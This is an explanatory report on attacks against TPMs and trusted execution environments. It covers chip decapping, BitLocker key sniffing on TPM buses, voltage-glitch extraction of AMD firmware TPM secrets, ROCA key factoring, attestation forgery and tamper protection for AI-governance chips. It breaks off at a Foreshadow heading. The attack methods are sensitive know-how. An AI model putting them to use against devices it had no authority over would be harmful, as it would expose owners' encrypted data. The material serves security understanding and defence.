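# Physical and cryptographic attacks on TPMs and trusted execution environments

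## What TPMs and trusted execution environments promise, and who may be holding them

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component, either a separate chip or a program in the processor's firmware, that stores cryptographic keys and records what software a computer started. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Most business laptops have a TPM, and Windows 11 requires one. TEEs matter mainly in servers, where cloud companies rent them out under the name "confidential computing". Both are meant to protect secrets even when the software around them is malicious, and both can give a remote party evidence of what a computer is running.

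Tamper resistance is how hard it is to extract a device's secrets or change its behaviour by physical means. No maker promises complete tamper resistance. Each designs to a threat model, a list of the attackers and attacks that the product should withstand. If an attack outside that list succeeds, the maker will not treat it as a defect.

### Key storage, measured boot and sealing

A TPM holds a few secret keys. Software can ask the TPM to use them to sign or decrypt data, but no command returns the keys themselves. Because its storage is small, the TPM usually encrypts other keys with one of its own and returns the ciphertext for the computer to store on disk. Copying the disk doesn't reveal those keys, because only the original TPM can decrypt them.

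The record of software comes from a procedure called measured boot. When the computer powers on, a small piece of firmware hashes the next piece before running it, which means that it computes a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. It sends the hash to the TPM. The second piece does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader for the core of the operating system. The TPM folds each hash into a register by the rule

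new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The registers that record the boot start from a fixed value, and software cannot set them directly. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order, and a malicious boot loader cannot erase its own trace afterwards. Measured boot blocks nothing, though. A computer with an altered boot loader starts as usual, only with different numbers in the registers. And the chain begins with a piece of firmware that nothing has measured, which everyone has to take on trust.

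To seal a secret is to store it so that the hardware releases it only to software in an approved state. In disk encryption, for example, the operating system encrypts the disk, then seals the key to the TPM's register values from a normal start. At the next start, the TPM releases the key only if the values match. Starting the machine from a USB stick produces different values, so the TPM withholds the key. Moving the disk to another computer also fails, because that computer's TPM can't unseal the key. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, commonly works this way without asking the user for anything, so the TPM releases the key no matter who turns the machine on. To reach the files, that person must still get past the login screen or intercept the key on its way to the processor.

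That difficulty depends on the kind of TPM. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, often from a maker of smart-card chips such as Infineon, with shielding and sensors to protect it if someone opens the package. It exchanges data with the processor over wires on the board. A firmware TPM is a program that runs on a small security processor inside the main one. On AMD machines this is the AMD Secure Processor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it as an ARM microcontroller that is on the same piece of silicon as the main cores and starts before them. A firmware TPM has no exposed wires to tap, but it lacks a discrete TPM's physical protections. It also shares its processor with other security functions, so a flaw in that processor can expose the TPM as well.

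### Trusted execution environments

Once a TPM has released a disk key, the operating system holds it, and whoever controls the operating system can read it. TEEs are meant to protect data while it is in use. In an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines, can read and change everything in their memory. With a TEE, the processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, decrypts it only inside the processor, and checks accesses so that other software cannot read or swap the contents. Results leave through an encrypted channel or go into encrypted storage (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). No TEE guarantees that a program will keep running, because the operator can still switch the machine off.

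Four products recur in what follows:

- Intel SGX protects selected code and data inside one application. The protected part is an enclave, which neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read.
- Intel TDX protects a confidential virtual machine, that is, a whole virtual machine shielded from its host. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) names the hypervisor, the host operating system and the cloud administrator as the parties it keeps out.
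- AMD SEV-SNP does the same on AMD's EPYC servers. Slides by Singh, of AMD, date it to the third EPYC generation, in 2021, and list protection against tampering as its main addition to two earlier versions that only encrypted.
- Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. On the H100, as Ansari (2026) describes it in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, keys fused into the chip at manufacture anchor a secure start and signed reports. It depends on a confidential virtual machine on the ordinary processor next to it, so an attack on Intel's or AMD's TEE can undermine Nvidia's too, a point that researchers quoted by SecurityWeek make about their own attack, TEE.fail.

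In October 2026 Intel announced that its coming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include SGX, according to Tom's Hardware (*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), interpreted the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies by protecting whole virtual machines.

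### Attestation, and the key beneath it

A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine cannot inspect the server in person, so they rely on attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code it is running. On SEV-SNP, attestation works roughly as follows.

1. Measurement. As the virtual machine starts, the AMD Secure Processor hashes its initial contents.
2. Request. The customer sends a random number, which the virtual machine passes on for inclusion in the report. This stops anyone from presenting an old report as a new one. The virtual machine can add the fingerprint of an encryption key it has just made, so that the customer knows whom the later connection reaches.
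3. Signature. The Secure Processor signs the report with a private key that it derives from fuses set when AMD manufactured the chip.
4. Certificate chain. AMD vouches for that key with a certificate, which a second AMD key signs, which AMD's root key certifies in turn. The customer needs to know only the root.
5. Remote check. The customer verifies each signature, compares the measurement with the one expected, checks that the firmware is recent enough, and only then sends any secrets.

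TPMs can also attest, by signing their register values. Intel's TEEs work in broadly the same way but use different components. In every case, the measurement identifies the code but is not evidence of its quality. Asad and colleagues point out that if the customer's own image contains a backdoor, the hardware will accurately report the backdoored image.

Attestation depends on the secrecy of the attestation key, the signing key inside the chip. The customer never sees the machine, only a short block of signed data. Anyone who has copied the key can write a report containing whatever measurement the customer expects and sign it on an ordinary, unprotected computer. The report passes every check because the manufacturer did certify that key, so the customer sends secrets that the attacker can read.

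A stolen key also does damage beyond the chip it came from. An attacker can buy one second-hand machine, extract its key and use it to forge reports. A customer who accepts reports from any genuine processor will accept these forgeries until the manufacturer revokes the certificate or the customer starts checking which individual chips belong to the cloud provider. Asad and colleagues note that researchers have already chained firmware flaws to extract the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys.

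### The thief and the cloud operator

How much physical protection these devices need depends on who has them. The holder may be a thief with a stolen laptop, a cloud operator running a customer's workload, or an owner whose own chip has to enforce somebody else's rules.

The thief can keep the laptop for as long as he likes and need not return it in working order. He wants one thing from it, usually the disk key. The rightful owner wants the TPM to protect that key and has every reason to set a PIN. Since the thief gains only the contents of a single disk, a TPM that takes months to break in a laboratory protects most people well enough, while one that can be broken in minutes with cheap equipment protects nobody. Tamper evidence, meaning visible traces of interference, is of no use here because the owner no longer has the laptop to inspect.

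A cloud operator has legitimate possession of many machines and wants to keep appearing honest. SEV-SNP's designers assume that the operator's software may be malicious. Their adversary can read and write the host's memory, decide which physical memory a virtual machine gets, and pause or copy the virtual machine at will. But the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the data center too. Asad and colleagues point out that, under this threat model, the company is untrusted as hypervisor operator but trusted as physical host. This makes sense if the worry is an intruder in the management software or an administrator working remotely, but much less sense if it is the company itself, or a government that can compel the company to send in a technician. Some operators are not even established companies. The Hacker News (2025) describes how WireTap, a memory-bus attack on SGX, could expose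 confidential transactions on several blockchain networks that rely on enclaves.

AMD and Intel set the same limit in their own documents. On 28 October 2025, AMD published *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) in response to TEE.fail, an attack that reads memory traffic through a device in the memory slot. It announced no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, left the company's earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged. With that statement, Intel had advised keeping servers in physically secure places and choosing cloud providers with independent physical security.

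Intel's technical paper is more exact, describing two modes of memory protection for SGX and TDX. The basic mode, logical integrity, encrypts memory and marks which parts belong to a TEE. The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, also adds a short authentication code to each line of memory.

| Protection of memory against | Software attacks, both modes | Physical attacks, logical integrity | Physical attacks, cryptographic integrity |
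|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Altering the data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Replaying old data | Yes | No | No |

The first row is marked "Partial" because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. This protects against someone who sees the ciphertext once, for instance after stealing a server's memory modules, but not against someone who watches it change and builds up a dictionary. The last row concerns freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written. Intel does not promise freshness against a physical attacker.

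Some physical attacks are still covered. Singh's slides promise protection from "offline" attacks such as cold boot, in which a person reads memory chips shortly after the power goes off. AMD has also fixed flaws it had no obligation to fix. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places an attack that requires physical access outside the threat model but lists firmware fixes for it, dated December 2025. AMD processors also now check at start-up for memory modules that misreport their layout, after the BadRAM attack exploited such modules.

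In a primer from a confidential-computing company, Asad and colleagues argue that the recent bus attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. They are right in the narrow sense that neither vendor had promised protection against such attacks. The same primer presents TEEs as replacing the operator's policies with "a cryptographic perimeter enforced by silicon", but protection against a person standing at the server still depends on those policies, in the form of locks, guards and contracts.

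### The owner who must obey the chip

The remaining case comes from proposals for governing AI, under which AI chips would report where they are, how much computation went into training a model, or whether their owner holds a valid licence. In some versions, the chips would stop working if the answer is unacceptable. The chip then has to constrain whoever possesses it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that chip security has mostly protected users' secrets, whereas under these schemes "the users themselves could be attackers". These users might be companies, or states with semiconductor laboratories, and would own thousands of chips.

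The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that handles everything going in and out. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs claims about the chip's use. Optionally, the circuit also blows a large number of microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the AI chip. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by states. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

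O'Gara and colleagues describe several unsolved problems. TEEs and the other available building blocks were designed for other threat models, and would become far more attractive targets in this role. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, but AI chips draw hundreds of watts. A protective enclosure has to let that heat out, and it also gets in the way of repairs. False alarms that are rare for one chip become regular in a cluster of thousands, where they could interrupt training. Meanwhile, some of the attackers' tools are getting cheaper, such as electron microscopes and the ion beams that can rewire a finished chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that verification through features built into AI chips will remain open to circumvention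 until research makes substantial progress.

Ansari argues for a lower standard. He sorts adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. Against the first two, he writes, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. A state can open a chip and edit its circuits, but such attacks "do not scale", because working on thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a very capable actor. Tamper evidence would then be enough. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating on nuclear commitments. A state that attacked its own chips would leave traces that an inspection or a comparison with a chip registry could find later. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, since it would affect a whole production run at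 once.

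## Taking keys from a TPM by opening the chip or tapping its wires

### Inside the Infineon chip

In February 2010, at the Black Hat security conference near Washington, Christopher Tarnovsky showed how he had got inside a TPM from Infineon, then the leading maker. Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, ran a small chip-analysis firm called Flylogic. The chip belonged to the SLE 66PE family, and satellite TV equipment and the Xbox 360 used related chips.

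The attack is possible because no secure chip's core can execute encrypted instructions. The chip can encrypt everything in its memories, but the data must still travel unencrypted somewhere inside it. Tarnovsky's (2010) slides, *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor*, describe finding that point as the main task.

He began with spare chips bought in bulk for pennies apiece. He dissolved their packages in acid, stripped the chips layer by layer and photographed each layer through optical and electron microscopes. He then stacked the pictures in Photoshop to plan a route through a working chip.

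The first obstacle on that route was a mesh of microscopic wires over the surface. Breaking its circuits disables the chip. Tarnovsky worked out how the circuits ran and bridged them with a focused ion beam workstation, which can cut a chip's wiring and lay down new conductors at sub-micron scale. He could then make holes 3 microns across without disabling the chip. He lowered fine needles through the holes onto the data bus, which carries instructions and data to the core, and recorded the traffic.

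The firmware also had traps. Robertson (2010), in *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*, an Associated Press report, quotes Tarnovsky comparing the chip to "a ticking time bomb if you don't do something right". No detailed account of how Tarnovsky avoided the traps is public, but his slides mention a fault attack, in which an attacker makes a chip compute wrongly and learns from the error. In this case, a momentary disturbance makes the core output more of its memory than it was programmed to.

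Tarnovsky took six months to work all this out. According to Redmondmag's *Black Hat*, the same reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially, but Tarnovsky said that once he had the method, he needed only six or seven hours for each further chip. At that rate, attacking a thousand chips at one workstation would take about 270 days of nonstop work.

Joerg Borchert, a vice president at Infineon, told Robertson that the company had known during testing that such an attack was possible, and that independent tests had found it too demanding to affect many users. "The risk is manageable, and you are just attacking one computer," he said. The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, called the attack "exceedingly difficult to replicate" outside a laboratory. It also said it had never claimed physical attacks were impossible for someone with enough time, equipment, know-how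 and money.

Borchert's point holds for disk keys, since each TPM protects its own, but it is weaker for the code inside the chip and for satellite TV. Redmondmag noted that the code could help someone manufacture counterfeits with backdoors, and Tarnovsky said his method would allow satellite TV piracy.

Tarnovsky could not say whether the technique would work on other makers' TPMs. Redmondmag reports that he obtained almost all of the code from one TPM, but he still had questions about how the chip worked. The six or seven hours is his own estimate, and neither press report describes him opening a series of chips at that pace or decrypting the disk of a computer in use.

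### How BitLocker's key reaches the processor

A thief who wants the files on a laptop usually doesn't need to open the TPM. BitLocker encrypts the data with a full volume encryption key, encrypts that key with a volume master key, and encrypts the volume master key with one or more "protectors". By default, the protectors are the TPM and a long recovery number for emergencies. If a protector leaks, the owner can replace the volume master key without re-encrypting the whole disk. All these encrypted keys are stored in a readable area of the disk, next to the data.

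In the default setting, a normal start goes like this:

1. The boot loader reads the sealed volume master key from the disk and passes it to the TPM.
2. The TPM finds the register values it expects and decrypts the volume master key.
3. The TPM sends that key to the processor. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key crosses the motherboard on a bus, a small set of shared wires, without any encryption.
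4. The processor decrypts the full volume encryption key, and with it the disk. Windows loads and shows the login screen.

A thief who turns on the computer starts the same sequence, and a probe on the wires doesn't change what the TPM measures. The volume master key crosses the wires before Windows asks for a password. With that key and the disk, the thief can use free software to decrypt the data on another computer. Compass Security, a security-testing firm, notes that Windows 11 uses this TPM-only mode by default.

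### Listening on the bus

A TPM's tamper resistance does not protect against tapping its wires. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM*, from March 2019, describes how Denis Andzakovic took volume master keys from an HP laptop with an older TPM 1.2 and a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 with a TPM 2.0, both made by Infineon. For the Surface he used a programmable circuit board that cost about NZ$40. The hard part was opening the case, which broke an already faulty screen, and soldering wires to the TPM. He credited the researcher Hector Martin with capturing a BitLocker key this way before him.

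Soldering soon became unnecessary. The TPMs in Andzakovic's machines used an older type of bus called LPC, but many newer ones use SPI, which lets several chips share the same wires. In a post for the security company WithSecure, Nurmi (2020) described an attack on a Dell Latitude E5470 whose TPM had no legs to clip a probe to. The TPM shared its bus with the much larger flash chip that holds the computer's firmware, which was easy to reach once he had removed the back cover. He attached his probes to the flash chip and captured the traffic in under a minute. He estimated that an attacker with automated tools would need the laptop for only a few minutes.

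Microsoft's guidance said that such attacks required skill and lengthy access to the machine. In 2024 Thomas Roth, who publishes as Stacksmashing, tested how long an attack would take. Hackaday reports that he extracted the key in 43 seconds with less than $10 of hardware. He had built a small board around a Raspberry Pi Pico, a hobbyist microcontroller, with spring-loaded pins that pressed onto an unused connector position inside a Lenovo ThinkPad X1 Carbon. The laptop was about ten years old, and Roth had designed the board for its layout in advance. The 43 seconds don't include copying the files or removing the drive.

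Results from an old ThinkPad might not apply to the laptops companies use now, so in 2024 the security consultancy NVISO attacked a Latitude E5470, the model Nurmi had used, running Windows 11 Professional. Its consultant Jonathan Prince chose the machine because its TPM works in the same way as those in current Dell Latitude and HP EliteBook laptops. The main tool cost about €300, and he estimated that the attack would take no more than a few hours in most cases. He also pointed out that a thief can write to the disk as well as read it, and so can take full control of Windows, extract stored credentials and perhaps enter the company's network. The price had fallen further by February 2026, when Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* listed bus sniffing among current threats and put the cost of the equipment at €140.

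Microsoft has never treated this as a flaw. When Andzakovic reported his results, the company replied that the behaviour was known, that it applied to all discrete TPMs, and that the default configuration did not cover such attacks. It said concerned customers should require authentication before start-up, as it had advised since 2008. Yet Microsoft also describes BitLocker's threat model as a common thief with "full physical access" and no password. Both statements can hold only if such a thief has no logic analyser. That was a fair assumption when the equipment was expensive and the soldering delicate, but it is a bad one for a company whose laptops hold data worth stealing.

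### What a start-up PIN changes

All these researchers recommend requiring the user to type a PIN before Windows loads. The TPM then doesn't release the key until it receives proof of the correct PIN, so a thief who turns on a stolen laptop can't read it from the wires. Guessing the PIN is slow because Windows configures the TPM to allow only one attempt every ten minutes after 32 failures.

A PIN also adds a step to BitLocker's key chain, which Quéré's *Privescing a Laptop with BitLocker + PIN* traces on an HP ProBook. Software on the computer hashes the PIN about a million times to produce a "stretched key", so each guess takes more computation. The TPM releases an intermediate key that is still encrypted under the stretched key, and only the decrypted intermediate key can unlock the volume master key.

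Anyone who knows the PIN can still take the key from the bus. An employee without administrator rights can enter his own PIN, record the bus, decrypt his disk and change Windows to give himself those rights. Quéré did this through a memory chip that shared the TPM's bus, and found it simpler in one respect than attacking a laptop without a PIN, because he knew exactly when the key would pass. Nurmi warns that someone could tap the bus while the rightful owner types the PIN. By Quéré's account of the key chain, that eavesdropper would get only the encrypted intermediate key, but he could then try PINs against it on his own hardware, without the TPM's limit on guesses, and would soon find a short one. A PIN doesn't protect a laptop that is already running, because the disk key is then in memory.

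Most users never set a PIN. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, found that Windows hides the option behind an administrator's policy setting and a command-line tool, and that PINs containing letters need a further setting. PINs also create ongoing work for organisations. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* warns that people who forget the PIN are locked out until support staff find the recovery key, and that computers which restart unattended for updates will wait for someone to enter it. Microsoft's workaround, Network Unlock, needs a wired connection to a company server.

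The YellowKey exploit is another reason, besides bus sniffing, to add a PIN. A researcher under the alias Nightmare-Eclipse published it in May 2026, and it reliably bypasses default BitLocker on Windows 11 for anyone with physical access, according to Schneier on Security's *Zero-Day Exploit Against Windows BitLocker* (2026). Windows Central reported that Microsoft recommended switching from TPM-only mode to TPM plus PIN while it prepared a fix.

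### Encrypting the conversation with the TPM

The TPM 2.0 standard has always included a remedy that requires no action from the user. The computer picks a random value, encrypts it with a public key belonging to the TPM and sends it to the TPM. Both sides derive a session key from the value, and the TPM uses that key to encrypt the secret it returns, so someone listening on the bus sees only ciphertext.

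Andzakovic (2019), Nurmi (2020) and NVISO (2024) each found that Windows did not use the feature for BitLocker. Later evidence suggests that this has not changed. The attack, as Wavestone described it in 2026, requires a machine without a PIN, with no exception for newer versions of Windows. Microsoft's main recent change to BitLocker addresses a different exposure. *Announcing hardware-accelerated BitLocker* (Sosnowski, 2025) describes new processors that keep the bulk encryption key wrapped in hardware, away from the main cores and memory. The TPM still protects the intermediate keys, and the announcement does not mention encrypting the TPM's traffic.

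Even if Windows adopted encrypted sessions, they would protect better against eavesdropping than against a device that impersonates the TPM. The boot software has to know that the public key belongs to the TPM. If it requests the key over the same wires without verifying it, a device spliced into them can supply its own key and read everything. Nurmi notes that Jeremy Boone's earlier research on such a device had already found drawbacks in the scheme, and Andzakovic expected that there would still be ways to retrieve keys. Nurmi and Andzakovic both preferred an extra factor such as a PIN.

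### Firmware TPMs and the voltage attack on AMD

A firmware TPM runs inside the processor, so it has no bus to tap. Reading the equivalent signals there would require costly probing of the silicon, which Jacob and colleagues had not seen anyone do. They instead attacked the AMD Secure Processor, which runs AMD's firmware TPM.

AMD's firmware TPM keeps its permanent data on the motherboard's flash chip, encrypted with keys derived from a secret unique to each processor. The AMD Secure Processor can use that secret, so anyone who can run code there can obtain what is needed to decrypt the data. The Secure Processor normally runs only firmware that AMD has signed, and as it starts, it checks that the public key for verifying those signatures is AMD's. Researchers defeated this check by putting their own key on the flash chip and briefly lowering the supply voltage during the check. Most attempts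 fail, so their equipment restarted the computer and tried again until the comparison came out wrong and the processor accepted their key. Their code then ran and sent out a value derived from the processor's secret. This attack needs wires on the motherboard, unlike Plundervolt, a voltage attack on Intel SGX that worked from software.

The equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for probes that made soldering unnecessary. After some practice, the team could break an unfamiliar machine in two to three hours. They broke a Lenovo laptop and two desktop processors, covering AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. Because the secret never changes, attacking the same machine again takes only a fresh copy of the flash chip's contents and about 15 minutes. An attacker could therefore extract the secret before the laptop reached its owner.

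This attack yields everything the TPM protects, whereas bus sniffing yields only the key that crosses the bus. The attacker can bypass the rules about register values and PINs because the TPM's program enforces them, not the encryption itself. The attack broke BitLocker's TPM-only mode immediately. With a PIN, BitLocker's own layer of encryption held, and the attacker had to guess the PIN at about 1,000 tries a second on a graphics processor. Jacob and colleagues estimated how long that would take from figures by the US standards body NIST on how predictably people choose PINs. Under those figures, a four-digit PIN is worth 2⁹, or 512, guesses.

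| PIN or password | Broken firmware TPM | Intact discrete TPM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 10 digits | 33 seconds | 7.3 months |
| 10 characters | 34 minutes | 41 years |
| 20 characters | 2.1 years | 1.3 million years |

The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll offered less protection because it relied on the TPM alone to check the PIN. An attacker who had compromised the TPM did not need to guess the PIN. The team proposed a fix to the tool's maintainers.

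AMD could not repair the processors it had already sold, because the weakness lies in their circuits and permanent start-up code. By then, Intel had equipped the security processor that hosts its firmware TPM with circuitry to detect such faults.

For a laptop with no PIN, Jacob and colleagues prefer a firmware TPM, because their attack is harder than tapping a bus. In nearly every other case they prefer a discrete chip, because it still limits PIN guesses. To their knowledge, nobody has extracted the full contents of a discrete TPM. Tarnovsky's claim that he could reach "all the keys and secrets" on Infineon's chip counts against that, although he reported taking only most of the code from a TPM. For a user who can remember a long passphrase, using one with either kind of TPM improves security more than choosing one kind over the other.

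### Guarding the back of the silicon

Tarnovsky's needles went in through the front of the chip, where the wiring is. The back is plain silicon, which infrared light can pass through, so a laboratory can observe the working circuits with a laser from that side without touching a mesh on the front. In February 2026, AMD acknowledged in *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* that academics had used such a method on its 7-series FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures, and that an attacker could recover configuration data that was supposed to stay encrypted. AMD placed the attack outside the threat model. In a bulletin on a related technique, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, it advised customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident enclosures or coatings.

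In November 2026 AMD announced its Versal tamper-resistant devices, which it describes as the first of their kind to guard against physical attacks on the back of the silicon. According to the press release, which TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* carries in full, a second piece of silicon containing sensors covers the whole back of the main one. If anyone removes or tampers with this cover, the device will not start. The chips also have improved detectors for voltage faults, including faults on two supply lines at once.

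These are specialised processors for defence, industrial infrastructure, financial technology and data-center networking. The announcement does not cover AMD's laptop processors, which have firmware TPMs, or the EPYC servers that run SEV-SNP. AMD expects to send out the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so independent laboratories have not yet tried to open one.

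## Attacks through mathematics and software: ROCA, Foreshadow and Plundervolt

### ROCA and the shape of Infineon's primes

Tarnovsky needed a laboratory and the chip itself to extract secrets from an Infineon TPM. In October 2017, researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner institutions announced an attack on many newer Infineon chips that needed only a public key, which owners share freely. The attack, called ROCA, computes the private key from the public one by exploiting the way a software library on the chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures.

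An RSA key pair comes from two large secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message or check a signature, but decrypting or signing requires p and q. Nobody has published a practical way to recover them from a properly generated 2,048-bit N.

To make a prime, a chip can pick a large random number, test whether it is prime, and try again if it isn't. This is slow on a small chip, and many candidates fail simply because 3, 5 or 7 divides them. Infineon's library avoided such candidates. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), worked out from the keys alone, without seeing the library's code, that every prime it produced had the form

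p = kM + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the first small primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a vary between keys of the same size. A power of 65537 has no factor in common with M, so none of those small primes can divide p. A published method by Joye and Paillier also rules out these factors, but does so safely by starting from a fresh random number each time. According to the team's slides, *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*, Infineon's version always started from 65537.

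A small example with M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 shows how much randomness was lost. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, and the powers of 17 leave only 12 different remainders when divided by 210. A sound generator would use all 48 remainders that share no prime factor with 210. Suppose the chip picks k = 1 and a = 1 for the first prime, and k = 1 and a = 3 for the second. Since 17³ leaves 83 when divided by 210, the primes are p = 210 + 17 = 227 and q = 210 + 83 = 293, and the public key is N = 66511.

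Dividing that N by 210 leaves 151, the same remainder as 17⁴. Multiplying two powers of 17 adds their exponents, so the product of two such primes always leaves the same remainder as some power of 17. Anyone who sees N can therefore check whether it came from this generator. A quarter of properly made keys would pass the check by chance in the toy case, but only about 1 in 2¹⁵⁴ would for real 512-bit keys. Nemec and colleagues' test took microseconds, recognised all of 3 million Infineon keys and wrongly flagged none of a million others. It helped owners find their weak keys, and would have been equally useful to attackers choosing targets.

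### Recovering the prime

In a 2,048-bit key, p is 1,024 bits long, but k and a together contain only about 310 bits of randomness. That is still far too many to guess, so the attacker guesses part of the prime and calculates the rest with a method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in the 1990s. The method can recover a prime factor of N from about half of the factor's bits.

If the attacker has guessed a correctly, he knows the remainder r that p leaves when divided by M, and only k is missing. The calculation goes roughly as follows.

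1. He writes down the expression f(x) = xM + r. At x = k it equals p, so p divides it.
2. From f and N he builds many more expressions that, at x = k, are all divisible by a high power of p, written pᵐ. He can do this without knowing p, because p divides both N and f(k).
3. A standard procedure called lattice reduction combines them into a new expression, g(x), with coefficients so small that g(k) must lie between −pᵐ and pᵐ.
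4. The only multiple of pᵐ in that range is zero. So g(k) = 0 is an ordinary equation, which a computer solves quickly. The solution gives k, and k gives p.

If the guess was wrong, the resulting number doesn't divide N, and the attacker tries the next one. For a 2,048-bit key this would take up to 2²⁵⁵ guesses, far too many to try. But M is 971 bits long, and Coppersmith's method needs to know only slightly more than 512 bits of p, so the attacker can discard some of the small primes in M and work with the smaller product that remains. In the toy case, discarding 7 leaves 30, and the powers of 17 leave only 4 remainders instead of 12. With a carefully chosen 553-bit divisor of M, Nemec and colleagues cut the number of guesses to about 21 billion, each of which took a fifth of a second.

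| Key length | Worst case on one processor core | Worst case on rented cloud computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

On average, the attack needs half the computation of the worst case, and the work divides perfectly among cores, so a thousand cores would break a 2,048-bit key within 51 days. The 3,072-bit keys are harder to break than the 4,096-bit ones because the library used the same M for both 3,072-bit and 2,048-bit keys, and that M reveals a smaller share of a longer prime.

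Nemec and colleagues factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1,024 bits, but not of 2,048 bits. At that length, they generated 137,000 keys on a card, exported the private halves to see which would be quickest to factor, and factored the 24 easiest, each within a week. The figure of 141 years is therefore an extrapolation, though a straightforward one, since every guess takes about the same time.

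The team held back its method for two weeks after the announcement to give people time to replace their keys, but others developed an attack sooner. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) describe how they inferred the form of the primes from the team's key-checking tool. Working part-time, they had attack software within a week that ran 5 to 25% faster than the announced speed.

### Identity cards, TPMs and a certificate

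The library dated from 2012 or earlier, and Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices contained it. *ROCA* (2017), the team's disclosure notice, reported about 760,000 confirmed weak keys. Many were on Estonian identity cards, which citizens use to sign documents and vote online. Estonia publishes its citizens' public keys, so the team could sample about a tenth of them. More than half the ordinary cards had weak keys, as did all the cards issued to "e-residents", foreigners who use Estonia's digital services.

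The Estonian authorities called large-scale vote fraud inconceivable because of the cost, which they apparently put at €80,000 for one card and €60 billion for all 750,000. But a fraudster would not need to break every card to change a close result. SecurityWeek traced the price per card to an early version of the attack, which the team had since made four times cheaper. Bernstein and Lange thought the true cost was thousands of times lower than Estonia's figure. The team's own estimate was higher than theirs, at up to $944 in electricity per key for someone who already owns the computers.

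About 24% of the 41 laptop models sampled had a TPM that generated weak keys. A TPM's storage root key protects the keys and sealed secrets on the computer's disk, so an attacker who factors a weak one can decrypt them all without the TPM. Nemec and colleagues concluded that a thief could then open a BitLocker disk even if the owner had set a start-up PIN. They did not test this attack, because BitLocker's storage format is proprietary and factoring the key would have been expensive. An attacker who factored a TPM's attestation key could forge the TPM's reports.

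Chips with the flawed library had passed security certification under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, and at level EAL 5+ of the Common Criteria, an international scheme. Infineon pointed out that Germany's information security agency had certified its prime generator without finding any mathematical weakness. Bernstein and Lange found no sign that the algorithm had ever had a public review. Nemec and colleagues partly blamed the incentives, because certification favours secrecy by awarding extra points when a design is difficult for attackers to obtain. Despite the secrecy, members of the same group had published the odd statistics of Infineon's keys in 2016, and Bernstein and Lange's "best guess" was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier, though they offered no evidence of an actual attack.

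Infineon learned of the flaw in February 2017, and by October Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates. The updates fixed the generation of new keys but left existing weak ones vulnerable, so CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) told European Union institutions to replace vulnerable keys as well as devices. Owners who could not update could generate an RSA key on an ordinary computer and load it onto the chip, or switch to elliptic-curve cryptography, which the library handled correctly. Estonia blocked the weak keys on its cards from 3 November.

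TPMs were harder to repair. The manufacturer permanently installs an endorsement key to prove that the TPM is genuine. If an attacker can factor that key, the owner cannot simply generate another, and most owners cannot replace the TPM without replacing the laptop.

### Foreshadow: reading an enclave through the cache

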